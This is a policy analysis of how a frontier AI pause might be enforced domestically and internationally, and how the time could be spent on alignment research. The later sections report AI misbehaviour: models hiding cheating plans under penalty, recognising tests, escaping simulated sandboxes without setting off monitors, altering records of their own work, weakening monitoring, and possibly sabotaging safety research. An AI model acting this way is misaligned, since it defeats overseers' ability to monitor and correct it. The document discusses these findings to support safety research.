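The government appears to have had a clear use for the extra time. On December 2 the NSA and two other US bodies urged organizations to move immediately to the newer encryption standards, and eight large technology companies backed them the next day. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years, so a pause of a few weeks could cover only the beginning of the work. But officials knew how to reduce the danger, whereas they have no finished standard to recommend against misaligned AI.

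A pause on one subject is narrower than a pause on frontier development, and in some ways harder to define. OpenAI can tell its staff not to ask a model about a particular code, but the model gets better at breaking it whenever the company improves its general mathematical ability. A mathematician working on an unrelated problem could also accidentally find a method that helps break the code. If the companies are right that breaking encryption would take a great deal of compute, inspectors monitoring chips could look for very large computing jobs, but they would probably miss a small team refining the idea behind the attack.

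The NSA has advantages over CAISSI. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this "like a secret regulatory regime" but approves of how officials and companies handled the encryption problem. A US government that wanted to pause AI development quickly might well turn to the NSA.

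Secrecy made sense here, since a detailed public order could have told other governments where to look for weaknesses. But secrecy would work poorly for an industry-wide pause. A company would have to trust that its competitors had received the same request and were obeying it, and it could hardly go to court over an order that officials would not acknowledge. The NSA learned of the danger from the companies, and a secret halt with no clear end could discourage companies from reporting the next one.

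Intelligence officials worried partly that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Stopping the research would limit how much there was to steal, but the companies' existing results would still be on their computers, and VandeHei notes that the companies are responsible for their own security.

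## Holding a pause when other countries keep going

An American pause would not bind developers in other countries, and the closest competitors are in China. Unless the US government was willing to fall behind, it would have to end the pause before Chinese developers caught up.

### Why a six-month lead might last a year

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with the US if the US halted development. That is longer than the American lead, which the group put at about four to eight months in August 2026, because Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American work and would soon have less to copy. They train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a method called distillation, and they adopt algorithms that American researchers discovered.

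How long Chinese developers would take to catch up during an American pause depends on how fast they could progress without new American work. Suppose their models are six months behind and normally improve as fast as American ones. At half that speed, they would need 12 months to close the gap. At three-quarters speed they would need eight months, and at one-third speed 18. Nobody knows how much they would slow down, because American companies have never all stopped at once.

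The effect on Chinese developers also depends on the type of pause. If American companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, their best models would stay on sale, and Chinese developers could keep distilling them. Chinese developers would slow down mainly after they had matched those models and had to make further progress alone. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders cannot easily distill, so the true lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest.

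If American officials learned of Chinese progress two months late, and companies needed another two months to restart training, a US government that refused to lose the lead would have to end a 12-month pause after eight months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models differ. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This second figure compares types of model rather than countries, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

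Other measurements make the gap between US and Chinese AI look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

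A developer can be far behind even when the gap in test scores is small. If the best American model scores 97% on a test and the best Chinese one scores 94%, the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes, and its developer might need many months to catch up. Scores can also be misleading because companies can train their models to do well on well-known tests.

Even a gap measured in months depends on the method. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scored 153 in November. The Chinese model came out ten months after the January model, which it beats, and four months after the July model, which it doesn't beat, so the gap could be reported as ten months or four. A smooth line through the American scores would reach 153 in April, which makes the gap seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers smooth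 lines because companies release models at irregular intervals.

The AI Futures Project's range is therefore reasonable, but a cautious official would plan for the short end. If the gap is four months and Chinese developers work at three-quarters speed, China would catch up in a little over five months. Allowing four months for late intelligence and restarting would leave the US about six weeks to pause.

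### The case that pausing alone would lose the race

Many American politicians would not accept even six weeks. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said in December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

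There are good reasons to agree with Scott. AI now speeds up AI research, so a country slightly ahead at the right moment might keep extending its lead. It could find flaws in its rivals' military networks or break their codes before they could respond, and those rivals might never recover. A pause would also weaken the lead that gives the United States leverage in negotiations, while China could agree to talks and keep training. And if the danger is that someone will build an AI that nobody can control, an American pause would not stop a Chinese company from building it.

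The AI Futures Project mainly replies that China could steal whatever poorly secured companies built, and that the US could speed up again if China kept racing. Better security might give the US a larger lead once AI became powerful enough to matter most. China might also slow down for its own safety.

The security argument works only if companies fix their security during the pause. The option to speed up again requires good intelligence about Chinese progress, which is fairly easy to get while Chinese companies publish their models, but they could stop. None of these replies addresses the risk of an uncontrollable AI being built in China after the US has stopped, which a pause by one country can at best delay.

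Supporters of a pause and national security officials share some aims. If chip controls reduced Chinese developers from half speed to one-third, a six-month lead would last 18 months instead of 12 during a pause. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead partly to buy time for managing risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that she wanted to rein in AI development and also keep American technology from the Chinese military. But Beijing might see tighter controls as proof that the US wants to keep China behind permanently, and become less willing to negotiate.

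### What rivals would have to let each other inspect

The AI Futures Project thinks that an international agreement could gain years, and potentially decades, of time. But each government would have to convince a rival that it was complying, and governments can cheat in ways that companies cannot. They can tamper with equipment before it reaches a data center, order staff to lie to inspectors, or put a secret facility on a military base. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers might be enough to police OpenAI, but probably not the Chinese or American government.

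Each country would first declare its data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors from the other country would visit, count the chips and install devices to monitor them. If the agreement allowed only inference, engineers could modify the networks so that groups of chips could still run models for customers but could not exchange data fast enough for a large training run.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme that would protect more of each side's secrets. Simple devices in every data center would record what the chips did. The two countries would also build a data center, which both would check, to analyze samples of the records without exposing the underlying data. This data center could, for example, rerun a job and report only whether the result matched what the owner had declared. Engineers would have to allow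 for the same job giving slightly different results on different chips. According to the report, political barriers will probably be much higher for some uses of AI, such as in weapons.

Undeclared chips would be a bigger problem than in a domestic pause because a country could hide many more of them than a company could. If a country had two million chips as fast as an H100 and hid 5% of them, it would have 100,000 hidden chips. Those could finish a training run in 90 days that would take a company's 5,000 hidden chips almost five years. Inspectors could check sales records and look for large power supplies and cooling systems in satellite images.

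The agreement would also need planned responses to violations. If a government's only options were to ignore a missing rack of chips or abandon the agreement, it would probably ignore the rack. The agreement could instead let it demand an explanation within days, then an inspection, and then a shutdown of the site until the dispute was settled.

Little of this equipment is ready. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo lists verification devices and kits for converting data centers to inference among the things that engineers still need to build. The AI Futures Project thinks that if an emergency came before the equipment was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily. People would then lose many of the AI services that a domestic pause would let them keep.

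*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a sample agreement, acknowledges that an agreement would have major downsides even if it worked as intended. The US would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The paper argues that racing to build superintelligence would be worse.

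### Plan A and breakout time

The most detailed design is "Plan A," from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the US and China would declare their compute and pause all new training runs, probably by limiting chips to inference. After long negotiations, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency," which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. A company would gain little from a breakthrough it had to publish. Buteau adds that governments would limit the growth of computing power and robots, and auction permits for both.

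Plan A would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction." Each country would put large data centers where the other could destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If China broke the deal, the US could destroy China's chips, but China could then destroy America's. This is meant to stop either side from suddenly using its accumulated chips to race.

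In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are countries with their own interests, not just convenient locations. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also bargain over their part in the chip supply chain. Friedman doubts that making data centers vulnerable would make the deal stable; a government that expected an attack might well strike first. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how governments would see each other's compute but saying very little about how they would make decisions. For example, someone would have to settle the matter if Washington thought a new model was safe and Beijing disagreed.

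A simpler proposal, published shortly before the leaders of the two countries met in September 2026, borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules allow to what they are meant to prevent. The deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that producing enough material for a bomb would take about a year, up from two or three months. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, such as models that can improve themselves without human help or carry out a biological attack.

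Suppose dangerous AI scores 100 on some scale, and a violator would need 24 months to get from 60 to 80 but only 12 to get from 80 to 100, because better models speed up research. If the rules allow models up to 80, the breakout time is 12 months. If inspectors take six months to discover the violation and governments take four more to stop it, they have two months to spare. But if the violator is twice as fast as expected, it reaches 100 in six months, just as inspectors discover the violation. With a limit of 60, the breakout time is 36 months, and even a violator who moves twice as fast needs 18.

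The proposal calls for a breakout time of two to three years for this reason. To achieve it, companies might have to delete their strongest models, including GPT-6. Governments would also limit how many chips anyone could own and tighten the rules if someone leaked a better algorithm. Unlike a fixed ceiling on capability, this approach ties the limits to how quickly governments can react.

Governments would find it hard to verify that a model had been deleted, however, because a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. They also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models are only four months behind, deleting every closed model would set a violator back by about four months of progress, so most of a three-year breakout time would have to come from limits on chips. New chips are easier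 to control than centrifuges, since only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, but millions of AI chips already exist.

| | Plan A | Breakout-time proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No new training at first, then only with published research | A minimum time between permitted and dangerous AI |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Companies may have to delete the strongest |
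| Response to cheating | Each side can destroy the other's data centers | Governments tighten limits, and could use force |
| Hardest judgment | When and how to resume training | How fast a secret project could move |
| Main weakness | Relies on third countries and deliberately vulnerable data centers | Relies on uncertain forecasts and on owners deleting every copy |

The breakout-time proposal would be easier to start because it requires neither public research nor data centers in foreign countries. Plan A is better suited to a long agreement because it includes a way to resume development. Either could collapse for political reasons. The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In early 2023, a Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

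### A hotline without inspectors

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The two governments also used different names for the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government referred to "AI incidents," while the White House referred to "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence."

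The channel could help if something like OpenAI's July breakout reached computers in China. American officials could explain that the attack was an accident and share what they knew about stopping it. But the channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything, and it helps only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963, nine years before the first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

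Wider diplomacy has produced even less to support a pause. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no common limits on risk, and neither the US nor China signed it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global framework within a year, and Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human control of AI.

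### Does Washington know where its chips went?

The US can limit Chinese progress without China's consent by controlling exports of AI chips. Until recently, these controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to close this gap in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

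The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that a data center will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also generally requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American companies.

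The limit is strict for a single site. With 760 H100s, a company would need more than 30 years to match what 100,000 could do in 90 days. The rule also adds together data centers that operate as one system. But a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, for a total of 14,000, without crossing the threshold at any of them, if those sites had no other Chinese customers. That arrangement would be poor for pretraining but quite useful for generating training data. A seller might also not know who was really renting the chips.

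The government had been slow to act. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a rule on worldwide access to AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. A year later, Quartz (2026) reported, the department issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licenses even for their operations abroad. The department said this requirement had applied since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime. The guidance also let data centers keep using the chips they had.

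The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, shows how slowly the US government can investigate. According to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. Seventeen months later, the departments still described the investigation as ongoing. A country with a breakout time of 12 months would have had time to break out of a pause in that period.

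A lack of skill may not fully explain the delay. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry came to a sudden halt. In their statement, the departments said instead that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection.

On December 1, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang answered questions from members of Congress for 11 hours. In *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, Gioino (2026) reports that a senior Democrat said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China, which he had earlier denied. Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had done on the company. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed.

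The departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. These are only the cases that investigators found. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips, five times the hidden 5,000 that would worry inspectors in a domestic pause. If China declared its chips under an agreement, American officials would want to compare the list with records of where exported chips had gone, but they do not have reliable ones.

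## Using the pause for alignment research

If the US paused alone, it might have only a few months before Chinese developers caught up. The value of a pause depends mostly on the research people do during it, because leaving chips idle would not make the next generation of AI safer.

### What the extra time buys

Carlsmith describes three abilities needed to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI without it becoming dangerous. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous a further step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop when safety requires it. A pause provides only capability restraint, but this gives researchers time for safety progress, since they need to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe before anyone builds it.

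Suppose companies reach a new level of capability every six months, and researchers need 12 months to learn how to make each level safe. The safety work will be six months late for the first new level, 12 months late for the second and 18 months late for the third. A single six-month pause at the start would let researchers finish the first level on time, but they would still finish the second six months late. Carlsmith therefore warns against picturing one pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers restraint that applies at every new level, with safety research continuing throughout.

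AI models could do much of this research, but they also speed up work on capabilities. If both went three times as fast, companies would reach a new level every two months, but the safety work would take four months and would still be late.

Carlsmith also estimates how much the research would have to achieve to justify the delay, since a pause would postpone a safe superintelligence that might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. But the estimate assumes an ideal pause that everyone obeys and that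 ends at the right time. A year with little safety research would postpone the same benefits and do very little to reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, would try to enhance human intelligence before working on alignment, because they doubt that people are currently intelligent enough to solve it. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, so a six-month pause would be too short.

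### Which research a pause would help

Some alignment research is mostly thinking and needs few chips. For example, theorists are trying to work out when a debate between two AI systems would expose a lie that a human judge could not spot alone. They can continue this work with or without a pause. A six-month pause would give them six months to work before frontier development resumes, and hiring would speed up the research only gradually because few people are qualified.

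Research on training methods needs much more compute. In 2025, OpenAI penalized a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat on its tasks. The model kept cheating but became less likely to write down its plans. To find a method without this side effect, researchers have to train many models in slightly different ways and compare them. A run of 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the 10^26 run described earlier, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. Twenty such runs would occupy 5,000 chips for six months, or 50,000 chips for less than three weeks. Product teams normally compete with safety teams for those chips, so a pause could help safety teams quickly.

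Access to models can matter as much as compute. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. Outsiders can study a frontier model's internal workings, which is called interpretability, only if the developer lets them.

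Tests for deception have a different problem, which is that models increasingly recognize them. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which made it behave better. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Researchers could build less obvious tests from records of real work, but companies hold those records.

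Finally, some questions concern models that do not exist yet, such as how to supervise an AI whose work no human can check. Researchers can simulate this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but nobody knows how well the results will carry over to those models.

| Research | What it lacks most | What six months could add |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Qualified people | A little progress, with no guarantee |
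| Training methods | Compute, and permission to train frontier models | Dozens of comparisons between methods |
| Interpretability | Access to models' internals | Blind tests of whether it finds hidden goals |
| Tests for deception | Tests that models do not recognize | New tests based on real work |
| Monitoring | Access, and ways to catch models that hide their reasoning | Better monitors for current models |
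| Supervising superhuman AI | The models themselves | Imitations of the problem using weaker models |

### Models are getting harder to monitor

The case for giving researchers time soon rests partly on how monitoring is changing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read this text and flag problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

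*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. The institute then tracked the properties relevant to oversight as it tested new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

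The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could therefore miss much more of its thinking than before. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified things out of their written reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this without instructions.

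The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated.

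These findings go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent. They found that better pretraining and some changes in network design helped models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give models more control over what they wrote.

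If AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, a pause would help even without any new discovery, because the best available model gets no harder to monitor as long as nobody trains a better one. Researchers could use that time to build monitors that examine a model's internal activity, or to look for training methods that keep its reasoning visible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved," which is why the institute considers oversight so important. The institute still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse by itself.

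### AI models as research staff

AI models could supply much of the labor that alignment research lacks. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety, proposing and testing their own ideas for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The comparison group was small, and the models could use the problem's numerical score to check whether an idea had worked.

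Progress on many alignment questions is hard to measure. A company can easily test whether a new model writes better software, but it cannot directly test whether the model would act against the company in a situation that has never arisen. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, which is a reason to use AI systems for alignment research while capabilities research is stopped.

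People would soon struggle to keep up with AI agents doing alignment research. If a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50, one chip can run 20 agents, and 5,000 chips can run 100,000. If each agent wrote one report a day and each of 1,200 human researchers could carefully check five a day, 94,000 of the 100,000 daily reports would go unread. Other models could sort the reports first, but the researchers would then be relying on those models' judgment.

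A misaligned model might also do poor safety research on purpose, for instance by leaving out the one test that would expose its successor. Supervisors could mix in problems whose answers they know, have models from different developers check each other, and ask people to repeat the most important experiments. Carlsmith thinks learning to make automated alignment researchers safe is extremely worthwhile, even if alignment proves difficult. He adds that a pause would have to leave them enough compute and access to sufficiently capable models. An order banning all AI assistance in research would rule out automated alignment research.

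### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Opponents of a pause in 2023 argued that it would make alignment research worse, because researchers could only have tested their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on and much of their theoretical work led nowhere. Amodei agrees about 2023. He says studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria."

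Events since then support this argument. Researchers limited to GPT-4 could hardly have studied how a group of agents might break out of a test environment and attack other companies. They would also have learned little about models that suspect they are being tested in nearly every evaluation.

But the same events weaken the argument against pausing now, because current models already show many of the failures that researchers want to study. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own work and weaken monitoring of internal jobs. Nobody has a reliable fix for such behavior, so researchers would be unlikely to run out of useful experiments in six months.

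The objection would become more serious during a long pause. After several years, researchers might have excellent methods for models that no longer mattered much, with no way to tell whether those methods worked on stronger ones. A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that theoretical alignment has received almost no effort, and that if researchers turn out to need stronger models, the pause can end and capabilities can increase slowly. That answer is reasonable if the government can restart development slowly.

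Researchers outside AI companies could use stronger models without anyone training new ones, because the companies already have internal models that are more capable than anything most academics have studied. Giving outsiders access would bring security risks, but it would let many more people work on current problems.

### A floor for safety research

The AI Futures Project would make companies set aside compute for safety, starting with a minimum of about 5%. A company could use this compute for its own safety research or donate it to outside AI safety nonprofits. In a full pause, 5% of the chips could be used for safety research while the other 95% served customers or stood idle. The group thinks adding safety research to a pause would be complicated but desirable.

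The 5% allowance is deliberately low so that officials could tolerate the result even if a company spent all of it on capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company normally uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, so if it misused the whole 5%, capabilities research would have about 8% of its usual compute. With a 25% allowance, it would have 39%, which would hardly be a pause. The group would therefore adjust the rules at 5% first, and raise the floor to perhaps 25% only once the system was producing safety progress without too much progress on capabilities.

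By default, a company would have to publish the code and results for everything it ran on the safety compute. Officials could approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any progress on capabilities.

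Requiring companies to publish what they learn from safety compute would spare regulators much of the trouble of telling safety research from capabilities research. Suppose a company uses $20 million of compute set aside for safety research and discovers a training trick that would be worth $100 million if competitors did not have it. If the company has to publish the trick, its competitors get it for free, so it would do better to use the compute for safety. An auditor would mainly have to check that the publication matches the record of what the company ran, which is easier than deciding why the company ran it.

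Publishing a discovery removes a company's advantage over its rivals, but all American companies could still use it when the pause ended, and a Chinese developer could use it immediately. The AI Futures Project is wary of making all American AI research public without an international deal, so it limits its publication rule to safety work. It notes that the downside of publishing is smaller if Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

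The rule could also make safety research less useful. A company that has to publish its code may run safety experiments on an old system instead of its current one to avoid revealing its best methods. The findings might then not apply to its newest models. More exceptions to the rule would encourage companies to use their current systems but would also make it easier to hide capabilities research. The group says it is unsure how many exceptions to allow, and it recommends trying a safety minimum of 5–20% before any emergency to find out.

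Publishing some results could be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor would help people who want to misuse models, and future models might learn from it if it ended up in their training data. The regulator could keep such results in a restricted library, open to approved researchers at every company.

The group considers one alternative competitive with publication. Companies could keep their safety research private while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much it would improve the companies' models. The regulator would then adjust the floor accordingly. This would let companies use their best systems without fear of leaks, but the auditors would need expertise that is in short supply. A government with few experts should probably begin with publication.

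The cost to companies depends on whether they could otherwise use the chips. Five percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending is about $2.5 billion. If customers wanted those chips, the company would lose revenue. If the pause would have left the chips idle, the extra cost would be mostly electricity.

### Choosing questions and sharing models

Someone has to decide how to use this compute. Britain has already set a public research agenda for its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. These topics are broad enough to allow many approaches. During a short pause, a government would want to add a few narrower questions that bear directly on whether development can safely resume, such as whether monitors can catch agents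 that try to evade them.

Company researchers know the most about how models go wrong, but they may favor work that also improves their products. Academics are more independent, but they have less experience with the largest models and may choose subjects that are easy to publish. A panel drawn from both groups could choose the research questions before the pause begins, and individual teams could choose their own methods. The panel should also reserve some compute for ideas its members don't favor, since nobody knows which approach to alignment will work.

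Researchers need different kinds of access for different projects. Someone testing whether a model lies may need only to send it questions and read its full reasoning. Interpretability researchers need to examine its internal activity, and anyone studying training methods must be able to train it further. Researchers would work most safely on the developer's machines, with no internet connection, so that no copy of the model left the building. The developer could check identities and security but should not be able to reject a project because the results might embarrass it.

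A recent British agreement shows that companies will provide this kind of help. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to help protect the country against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic's contribution, worth up to £100 million, includes credits, access and technical support. A government could ask for similar help with alignment research, although during a pause it would want a legal right to access the models.

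The companies' capabilities researchers would be the largest source of extra staff. Many of them already know how to train and test the models, and a pause would leave them with less to do. Some would be reluctant to change fields, and others might use safety projects to try out ideas for the next model. Publishing the projects' results would discourage this. A company could also pair each newcomer with an experienced safety researcher, but it would have to make sure that supervision left the experienced researchers time for their own work.

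### Britain's Alignment Project

Public funding for alignment research is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. The UK's Alignment Project, which funds this research, began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said at the time that alignment progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development." By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies among the backers.

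The £27 million is about $36 million, which OpenAI spends on compute in a little over six hours. In February the government awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Even if those projects received the entire fund, they would average £450,000 each, enough to employ a few researchers for a couple of years but not to train large models.

The fund also moved slowly. AISI's *How to apply* gives July 30, 2025, as the launch date and September 10 as the application deadline. The government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, almost seven months after the launch. That is a respectable pace for a research funder. The US Energy Department's main competition for time on its supercomputers is no faster, since scientists apply by June and start work in January. But a government that launched such a competition on the first day of a six-month pause would choose the winners after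 the pause had ended.

Researchers cannot count on another funding round soon. In February the government said one was due to open, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government promised the institute more money, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts at £120 million ($161 million). It will pay for testing AI systems and writing technical standards as well as research, so only part of it will reach alignment researchers.

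Public funders could do more by arranging access to the companies' compute than by trying to buy it. They could also keep a list of projects that reviewers had approved but that they had no money to fund. Those projects could then start within weeks of a pause.

### Six months with a million chips

Suppose the American frontier companies have a million chips as fast as an H100, and the government pauses development for six months and requires that at least 5% of them be used for safety research. That minimum would provide 50,000 chips, about nine times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has, and up to 36.5 million chip-hours a month. Suppose also that 1,200 people take part: 600 from the companies' safety teams, 300 capabilities researchers who switch to safety research, and 300 people from universities and nonprofits.

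The researchers could not all start on the first day. With good preparation, the project might run at 10% of capacity in the first month, 50% in the second and 90% in the remaining four. This would equal 4.2 months of full operation, or 153 million chip-hours and 420 researcher-years. Without preparation, the first two months might go entirely on contracts, security checks and arguments about the agenda, leaving the equivalent of only 2.4 months of full operation, or 88 million chip-hours and 240 researcher-years. Preparation would increase the useful time by three-quarters.

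Preparation would have to begin at least six months before the pause. Officials would vet the outside researchers, agree with companies on access and publication, and choose the main questions. Engineers would set up isolated machines with the necessary software and have a small team test them. Measurements of how well current methods work would also be needed, because without them no one could show that anything had improved.

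The organizers might divide the chips like this:

| Work | Chips | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 20,000 | A method reduces misbehavior in two companies' models, even when they do not suspect a test |
| Monitoring | 10,000 | New monitors miss fewer than 5% of simulated escapes |
| Interpretability and blind audits | 10,000 | Independent teams find most of the hidden goals that others have planted in models |
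| AI research agents | 5,000 | People can reproduce the agents' most important findings |
| Repeating experiments | 5,000 | A public list of which results held up and which did not |

The 20,000 chips for training methods could complete about 47 runs of 10^24 operations in four months at 90% use. The order would have to allow these runs explicitly. Researchers would also need to train existing frontier models further, which could accidentally make them more capable. The companies should keep the resulting models on the research machines and out of their products and other research.

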